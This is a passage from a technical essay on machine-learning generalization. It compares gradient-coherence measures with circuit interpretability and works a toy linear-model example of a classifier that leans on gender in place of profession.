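A more substantial question is whether averages over a whole network can explain selective learning. A language model might learn a general rule for plurals while memorizing phone numbers, and a single value of α can't explain why it treats the two differently. The average can also hide memorization in a single layer, as with AlexNet. Measuring coherence separately for each group of examples and each part of the network could address this, but it requires choosing the groups and parts, and summed gradients can hide the circuits that would guide the choice. A gradient explanation of selective learning may therefore need interpretability to identify which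 groups and parts to measure.

Circuit explanations also depend more on human understanding than gradient explanations do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalize, though they grant that some models may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics" instead. Gradient explanations don't need this conjecture, because thousands of small regularities that no one could name might still produce gradients that agree. If every attempt to find a circuit explanation failed for a network that generalized well, that would be a problem for the circuit approach but not for the gradient approach.

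### A shared feature that fails on new data

In the biography experiment by Marks and colleagues, the training set contained only male professors and female nurses. We can imitate this with a two-input linear model. The first input is 1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse. The second is 2 for a man and −2 for a woman, so gender is the stronger signal. The correct output is 1 for professors and −1 for nurses.

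Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at the weights (0.2, 0.4). For a male professor the model outputs 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so it fits the training data perfectly. For a male nurse it outputs −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and wrongly predicts "professor". It also mistakes female professors for nurses, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50 percent.

Gradient coherence does not detect this. All the training gradients are identical, so α is 1 and filters based on agreement would change nothing. The model is perfectly stable and has no generalization gap on new biographies from the same source. λ does not help either, because it is ½ for every solution that fits the training data, whether it relies on profession or gender.

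Changing the inputs does show that the model relies mostly on gender. Setting gender to zero lowers the output for a male professor from 1 to 0.2, while setting profession to zero lowers it only to 0.8. With gender removed, the model outputs 0.2 for every professor and −0.2 for every nurse, so it classifies all four groups correctly.

Gradients can also reveal the problem if we have a labeled example that breaks the pattern. Before training, the gradient is (−1, −2) for a male professor and (−1, 2) for a male nurse. Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so we can tell that a small step on the professor would increase the loss on the nurse, even if we don't know that the second input stands for gender. Both approaches need something that isn't in the training data. The gradient comparison needs a labeled exception to the pattern, and the circuit analysis needs a person to judge that gender shouldn't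 matter.

In real networks, the circuit analysis also depends on finding the right features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment with sparse autoencoders designed to capture rare concepts. Without retraining the classifier, it reached 88.5 percent accuracy on the worst of the four groups, compared with 76.0 percent for an ordinary autoencoder, which suggests the ordinary one missed some of the features involved. This version of the experiment used the balanced data to choose which features to remove. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method to find circuits for the same task in three language models. It did about as well as Marks and colleagues' approach, but a person still had to identify the gender features.
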